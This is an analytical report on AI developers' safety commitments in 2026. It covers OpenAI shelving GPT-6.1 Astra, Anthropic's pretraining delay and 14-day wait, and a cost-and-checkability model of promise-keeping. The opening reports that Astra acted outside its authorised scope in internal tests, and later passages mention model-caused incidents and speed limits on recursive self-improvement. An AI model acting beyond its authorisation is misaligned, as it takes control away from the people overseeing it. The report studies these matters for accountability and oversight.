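OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the model because it sometimes acted outside its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU reports that OpenAI researchers raised the concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

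OpenAI's framework commits the company not to release a High or Critical model until it has sufficiently reduced the model's risks. That commitment almost certainly covered the new version, because GPT-6 Astra was already at the Critical level. By holding the new version back, OpenAI gave up a flagship launch in a close race, though customers could still use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. California was already investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and another incident caused by a newly released model would have been very damaging. This pressure may well have made the decision easier, but OpenAI still kept its promise.

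### Two delays in one essay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model, and many reports described this as a delayed release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) refers to a release in its headline, although the article explains that the company had pushed back training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) has a similar summary.

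*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post by StanislavKrym on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Anthropic did this mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. It did not interrupt a run, since none was under way.

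Reports of paused releases have some basis, because Amodei also described launch delays separate from the training delay. Anthropic had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that slower launches, both inside the company and to customers, had led to "costly delays". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also lists the paused launches separately from the training delay. The six weeks apply only to the start of pretraining. None of these reports names the postponed models or gives a release date, so how long the launches were delayed is unknown.

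Anthropic kept selling new models during this period. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post by a software engineer.

Anthropic had already told investors in its IPO filing on 26 October that it was delaying the pretraining of a new frontier model for more than a month. The filing attributed the delay only to concern about theft of model weights and intellectual property, which a company that sells access to its models would want to prevent for purely commercial reasons. The essay added alignment to the explanation five weeks later.

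Anthropic had not promised the delay. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" of improving AI models, but he did not say how much or when Anthropic would slow down. In the second essay, he confirms that Anthropic had committed to only one unilateral step, admitting embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone. On that reading, Anthropic did somewhat more than it had told investors to expect.

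### What six weeks cost

Amodei called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, so six weeks would equal 8 to 18 weeks of progress at the earlier pace.

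Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks but continued smaller internal research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Better methods found during the delay can make the January training run more effective, and the company can keep improving its existing models. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the later start delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, based on the group's model. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

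Both claims can be true, because a later start can reduce Anthropic's sales and its lead while barely changing when anyone builds a dangerous system. Anthropic's own losses measure how much it gave up through its restraint, and the two or three days measure how much that restraint improved safety.

According to Mathur, Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Nolan reports that the first group moved indefinitely. Both groups would otherwise be making the company's models more capable, so moving them may set the company back more than the six weeks did.

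Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% at $106.45 on the day of the announcement. This doesn't necessarily mean that investors saw no cost, because they had other reasons to buy. The shares were due to join the MSCI share indexes after the close, and funds that copy those indexes had to buy them. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported that the shares had gained about 11% the previous Friday and another 3% before Monday's opening. The rise was about 7% at the open and more than doubled by the close, which fits index buying. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) also credits new buy recommendations from several investment banks and the essay itself, which calmed some investors' worries about how Anthropic develops its models.

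The price was swinging widely anyway. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), a German market report, gives a low of $73.85 on 25 November and a high of $123.20 on 3 December.

Investors had known about the delay since October, so the price before the essay should already have reflected most of the delay's expected cost. The rise on 30 November is therefore poor evidence of how much the delay cost, though it makes it unlikely that investors saw the essay's new announcements as a serious loss. Anthropic's filing is better evidence of what the company expected. In it, Anthropic warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

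### Doubts about the reason

Several people suspected that Anthropic's pause delayed its work less than it seemed to. On LessWrong, a commenter asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway, as a normal part of training. Another commenter replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it.

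*Same Song, New Ticker* similarly complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin, and that Anthropic decides when its own security is good enough to start. It still argues that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Anthropic may have delayed because it lacked the computing power for a November start. By Mowshowitz's account, it has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing and will still need more. Rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption circulated on the weekend before the essay, but Anthropic has not confirmed them and some experts dismissed them as overblown. The rumours surfaced a month after the filing, so a breakthrough could explain the delay only if it happened much earlier than they did.

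METR's evaluators inside Anthropic are the outsiders best placed to check what date the company had planned, what it used its computers for in the meantime, and whether the improvements to security and alignment were real. They could then publish what they find.

Some critics doubt Anthropic as a whole. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the company over AI safety, spoke at a protest outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day Anthropic went public. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Mowshowitz is more measured in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders don't notice. Three delays in one year show that Anthropic sometimes holds back,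 but a full assessment would also have to include the models it could have delayed and didn't.

### The 14-day wait

Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. During the wait, staff may use the model for work on security, alignment and safety if Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. Amodei described this as a small step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI models build better successors without human guidance. He wants a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

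The wait slows research only a little at present because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would make capabilities research 20% faster, a company that waits 14 days loses 14 × 0.2 = 2.8 days of progress at the old speed. If the model would double the speed, the company loses 14 days. So the wait sets research back further as models become better at research, which is also when companies will be most tempted to skip it.

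Lifland calls the commitment "non-negligible". His group's model suggests that keeping it throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In the model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would cause delays of about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These are all medians of very uncertain forecasts, but the 14-day wait does much better than the six-week delay.

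The promise will be difficult to check because Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. The same experiment can also serve both safety and product development. For example, research on making a model follow instructions more reliably would improve its alignment and make it a better product. Anthropic could make the promise much easier to verify by logging every job that uses a new model during the 14 days and letting METR inspect the log.

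### Promised and unpromised delays

When calculating how often developers keep a promise, this report counts every occasion on which the promise applied, including delays that fulfilled it and releases that went ahead because the developer judged its safeguards sufficient. It leaves out delays that nobody promised. Dividing a company's delays by its releases would produce a rate, but a high rate could mean that the company is careful, that its models are unusually dangerous, or that it often misses its schedule.

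| Promise | Occasions | Kept | Partly kept | Broken | Unverifiable | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release until the risk is sufficiently reduced (OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safeguards while developing a Critical model (OpenAI, September 2026) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sufficient safeguards before release (Anthropic, launches postponed in 2026) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
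| A longer delay if safeguards fall short in January (Anthropic) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve later ones (Anthropic) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

OpenAI's September pause counts as a partly kept commitment because the company's safeguards failed before it stopped the work. Anthropic's postponed launches count as unverifiable because it is unclear whether the company was obliged to postpone them. Its scaling policy required it to wait if the weak safeguards concerned biological weapons, but probably not if they concerned hacking. OpenAI's August pauses are not counted here because the tally for capability thresholds already includes the promise to halt development at the Critical level.

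None of the other eight delays fulfilled a promise. Four were OpenAI's (GPT-2, GPT-4, Voice Engine and the open-weight model), three were Anthropic's (Mythos, the training environments and the start of pretraining), and one was Meta's.

The table also omits two broader statements from 30 November. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Neither company said what evidence would persuade it to stop, so no future event could clearly count as an occasion for stopping.

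## Whether cost and checkability explain the pattern

Developers have kept some expensive promises, as OpenAI did when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and broken some cheap ones, such as publishing a system card on time. One hypothesis is that a developer keeps a promise when doing so costs little, or when outsiders would notice a breach and penalize the developer for it.

### The rule

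As an inequality, the hypothesis is that a developer keeps a promise when

B + pL > C.

B is the direct benefit of keeping the promise, such as extra business from customers who want to see a safety report, and C is the cost of keeping it. L is what the developer loses if outsiders notice a breach, and p is the chance that they notice. Keeping the promise is worth B − C to the developer, and breaking it has an expected value of −pL. Keeping it is therefore better when B − C > −pL, which rearranges to the inequality above.

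The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a safety report costs a developer $3 million, mostly because the launch has to wait for it, and brings in $1 million of business (B). Breaking the promise to publish it costs $10 million in lost trust (L) if outsiders notice. If the chance that they notice (p) is 90%, B + pL is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = $10 million, which is more than the report costs, so the developer publishes. If the promise concerned something hidden inside the company and the chance were 10%, B + pL would be $2 million, which is less than the cost, and the developer would break the promise. The break-even chance is (3 − 1)/10, or 20%.

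A developer may not bear the whole loss. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that an entire industry often pays when self-regulation fails. If five companies shared the $10 million loss equally, the one that broke its promise would lose only $2 million. B + pL would then be $1 million + 0.9 × $2 million = $2.8 million, and the developer would break the promise even though outsiders would almost certainly notice.

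Developers have a third choice, to withdraw the promise. Suppose announcing a weaker policy costs $1.5 million in bad publicity. The table shows the net result of each choice.

| Chance that outsiders notice a breach | Keep | Withdraw | Break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −$2 million | −$1.5 million | −$9 million |
| 10% | −$2 million | −$1.5 million | −$1 million |

If the rule is right, developers should openly withdraw costly promises that outsiders can check, and quietly break costly promises that they can't.

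### What a $1 million fine can do

Most of these quantities are unknown for real companies, but part of L is known under California's SB 53, which has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Gallagher compares that with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion and Anthropic's revenue, then approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

If finishing a safety report delayed an Anthropic launch by a week, and the delay cost 1% of that week's revenue (an invented figure), the company would lose about $3.8 million. Even if California were certain to notice a missing report and impose the maximum fine, the fine would be only about a quarter of that loss.

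Besides incurring a fine, a developer found to have broken the law might alarm its customers and investors. SB 53 may matter more through p, the chance that a broken promise is detected, than through L, the resulting loss. Ziosi and her co-authors describe the law's aim as generating evidence about AI risks, and a company that must publish a report can't easily hide that it has none. But the fine alone is only large enough to protect promises that cost very little to keep.

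### Chemical companies without penalties

American chemical manufacturers tried self-regulation without penalties in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had fallen sharply, partly because of the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The manufacturers' trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

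Responsible Care's design resembled that of AI safety frameworks. It required companies to reduce waste but let them choose how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to verify the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the programme but had never done so.

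King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, worked. They used mandatory emissions reports from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 US factories and about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Then they measured how quickly members and non-members improved.

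Members of the Responsible Care programme started out dirtier than similar companies and improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. They were therefore cautious about claiming that membership made companies worse, but more confident that it hadn't made them improve faster. Emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, and non-members' improvement sped up after the programme began, while members' did not. They suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it.

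The study measures pollution, not whether companies kept their promises. A company could follow every code and still pollute as much as before, because it chose its own targets. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who can find out what each company does. Later, less rigorous evidence supports this conclusion. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article from the Tuck School of Business, reports that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check members. Chemical Processing reports that Responsible Care later added mandatory compliance and auditing.

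### Treaties that ask for little

Countries usually comply with treaties, even though few treaties carry penalties. Some scholars concluded that enforcement hardly matters and that most breaches come from unclear wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argued that high compliance may only show that the treaties required little.

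"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" illustrates the argument with a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75% less than before, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. Orchestras in both districts make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, governments choose which treaties to sign and seldom negotiate ones they expect to break.

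Downs and his co-authors therefore measure a treaty's "depth", or how far it requires countries to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of a tariff agreement, both sides would charge 100% without a treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut in tariffs. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Their historical evidence is suggestive but less clear-cut. World trade rules gained stronger enforcement as they became more demanding, but some deep arms reductions had no penalties. Downs and his co-authors discount those reductions because they came as the Soviet Union was collapsing.

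The promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit required almost nothing new of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which already had frameworks. Correcting for depth by leaving out those three lowers the share of signatories that kept the promise from 56% to 46%, or six of thirteen.

### The tallies side by side

The table combines the tallies for every type of promise but leaves out eight promises that are not yet due. It groups promised delays with capability thresholds, and it separates rules for customers from limits on a developer's own business because their costs differ widely. The ratings for cost and checkability are rough judgements. The last column leaves out occasions that can't be verified.

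| Type of promise | Cost | Can outsiders check? | Kept | Partly kept | Broken | Withdrawn | Unverifiable | Share kept where the outcome is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reports and frameworks | Low | Yes | 23 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 23 of 36 (64%) |
| Outside testing | Low to moderate | Partly | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Watermarking | Low | Images yes, text no | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 of 4 (75%) |
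| Information sharing and flaw reports | Low | Partly | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Usage rules for customers | Moderate | Barely | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Limits on the developer's own business | High | Partly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Capability thresholds | High | Partly | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Weight security | High | Barely | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 0 of 1 (0%) |

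As the rule predicts, developers kept cheap promises more often than costly ones (70% versus 35% of those whose outcome is known). All nine withdrawn promises were costly, which fits the idea that developers would rather publicly withdraw a costly promise than publicly break it. Companies broke eight cheap promises outright, but seven of those breaches came from companies behind the frontier, most of which missed the Paris deadline.

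Seven types of promise, split here into eight rows, are very few to compare. The three costly rows have the three lowest shares, and if cost made no difference, the odds of this would be one in 56. Without the row for weight security, whose figure comes from a single occasion, the odds are one in 21. The same few companies also appear in nearly every row, and whoever rates the costs already knows how the promises turned out. Costly promises also differ from the others in ways besides cost, such as how much a rival gains when a developer keeps them.

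Developers seem less likely to keep promises that are easier to check. Safety reports are the easiest promises to check, yet developers have kept a smaller share of them than of any of the other four cheaper types.

### Breaches that nobody sees

The likely reason is that outsiders see every missing report but very few failures of other kinds. Suppose developers break two promises equally often, on 30 of 100 occasions. If outsiders notice 90% of breaches of one promise and 10% of breaches of the other, they will count 27 breaches and 3, so the promise that is harder to check will look more reliable. Even if developers broke that promise on 60 occasions, outsiders would count only 6 breaches. A list of known breaches can therefore make the rule look false when it is true.

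Coding hidden cases as unverifiable avoids giving developers credit for them, but it doesn't reveal what they did. For weight security, the true share kept could be from 0% to 94%, depending on what happened on the sixteen unverifiable occasions, and for information sharing it could be from 59% to 94%. The tallies can give some idea of whether cost matters, but they can't show whether developers behave worse when nobody can check.

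King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law required companies to report their emissions, whether or not they belonged to the programme. AI has no equivalent source of data on weight security or internal research. Embedded evaluators could provide one if they checked past promises as well as current risks.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Occasionally insiders reveal what happened to a promise that outsiders couldn't check. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The table omits this promise because it fits none of the seven types, but it is the best available example of one that was both costly and hard to check.

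OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it had never received anything close to 20%. The team's share came from a budget that the company revised each quarter, and senior staff routinely refused the team's requests for more chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker in 2026 put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

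The wording made the promise very hard to check, even inside OpenAI. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% at first and most of the total in the last year. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could argue that other alignment research counted towards the total. Although the four years don't end until July 2027, the promise is best counted as broken, because OpenAI dissolved the team it had called its main research bet and has not shown that the computing power went to the same problem elsewhere. The evidence for the team's small share of computing power comes mostly from anonymous sources.

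This outcome fits the rule. Chips that the team used couldn't train or run OpenAI's products, and the direct benefit of the research was distant. Outsiders couldn't see the company's computing budget. Departing employees also had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested equity if they criticised it, which made them less likely to reveal a broken promise. Sam Altman said that he hadn't known about that provision and that the company had never enforced it.

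Cost does not fully explain the breach, though. OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, not of what it obtained later, so the promise became easier to keep as the company grew its supply. If its computing power then quadrupled, for example, the promised amount would have been only 5% of the new total.

### Late reports and voluntary delays

Late system cards don't fit the rule well. By the developers' own accounts, most of the expensive work was already done, and the gaps were easy to see. The rule could still hold if the main burden was delaying the launch until the card was ready. It could also hold if L, the developer's loss from a breach, was close to zero. Users kept using Gemini 2.5 Pro while it had no card, and if a developer loses nothing from a breach, it doesn't matter how many people notice. Easy checking helps only when someone with influence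 over the developer reacts to the breach.

The scholars whom Downs and his co-authors criticised would offer a simpler explanation, that somebody failed to coordinate the launch and the paperwork. This is plausible for several broken commitments that would have been easy to keep. For example, OpenAI gained nothing by misdirecting its email about the Medicare break-in.

Developers have also held back models when, under the rule, they had little reason to. Without a promise, nobody can punish a breach, so a developer should delay a model only if the direct benefit exceeds the cost. That benefit may be larger than it looks, since a delay can prevent an accident the developer would have to pay for. A reputation for caution may also be worth money to a company about to sell shares. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to balance safety research and public messaging about safety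 against model development while both prepared for stock market listings. On 28 August, OpenAI ended its hold on its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

A supporter of the rule can explain any act of restraint by assuming that B was large enough. Nobody outside the companies can measure B, so these cases neither confirm nor refute the rule.

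In one week of February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and, two days later, refused to drop its two limits on military use. The same leaders made both decisions, and both promises were costly to keep. They may have dropped the pledge because a pause would have stopped the company's main business while its competitors carried on. They may have kept the military limits because giving in to a public ultimatum would have looked far worse than rewriting a policy. Both reasons fit the idea that cost explains which promises developers keep, but the decisions could also mean that Amodei cared more about the military limits.

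### Wording and commercial benefit

Vague wording might explain some breaches without any calculation by the developer, but it can't explain all of them. If nobody agrees on what a promise requires, developers will sometimes fail to do what critics expected. Downs and his co-authors discuss a 1920s naval treaty that didn't define "naval base", which made it hard to say whether Japan had broken the ban on new fortifications. Japan also built a cruiser 20% larger than it had announced, which ambiguity doesn't explain. Similarly, OpenAI could blame unclear wording when critics objected to its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, but xAI released a model that exceeded a numerical limit it had set.

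Developers write most of their safety promises themselves. A company that expects a promise to become expensive has good reason to phrase it loosely, so vague wording may result from high cost. Comparing companies can't separate the effect of cost from that of checkability unless some companies made the same promise precisely and others vaguely.

The rule already includes commercial benefit, as B, and some of the best evidence supports it. Wang and colleagues found that all sixteen White House signatories reported their models' strengths, but even OpenAI, the top scorer, earned no point for reporting its models' limitations or suitable uses. A paragraph about weaknesses takes no longer to write than one about strengths, and outsiders can check for either just as easily, so the main difference is that weaknesses may put customers off.

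### Safety culture

David Robinson oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework. He resigned in October 2026 and argued in an essay for The Atlantic that rules and laws aren't enough. "We need to talk about culture," he wrote, in a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. He said that, as far as he knew, he had never had a colleague with experience in aircraft or nuclear reactor safety.

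According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he complained that OpenAI fixes problems only after they appear. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct", but thought the company's practices had been adequate for the less capable models of a year earlier.

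Culture is most useful for explaining the cases that fit the cost rule worst. A careful organisation finishes a model's safety report before launching the model, even if no one would punish it for launching early, and it finds the right person to call when its software breaks into a government website. Culture could also explain why a company delays a model without having promised to.

Explaining a company's record by its culture is usually circular, because outsiders infer the culture from the record. Comparing companies that made the same promise is a fairer test. Anthropic published five of five safety reports on time, which fits its reputation for taking safety seriously. But a developer that published on time at the group's overall rate of 82% would still have a perfect record over five releases about 38% of the time. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's culture is stronger than OpenAI's, but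 that much of Anthropic's staff doesn't share it. Anthropic's culture also didn't stop it from dropping its pledge to pause when its leaders judged that the cost had become too high.

Robinson's nuclear example also involves more than culture. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. King and Lenox cite research that credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents, but they note that it had few members, regulation limited competition between them, and a government regulator could act on its findings. The institute twice passed its findings to that regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. An AI developer that wanted the same culture would have to build it without that regulatory pressure and while facing much stronger competition.
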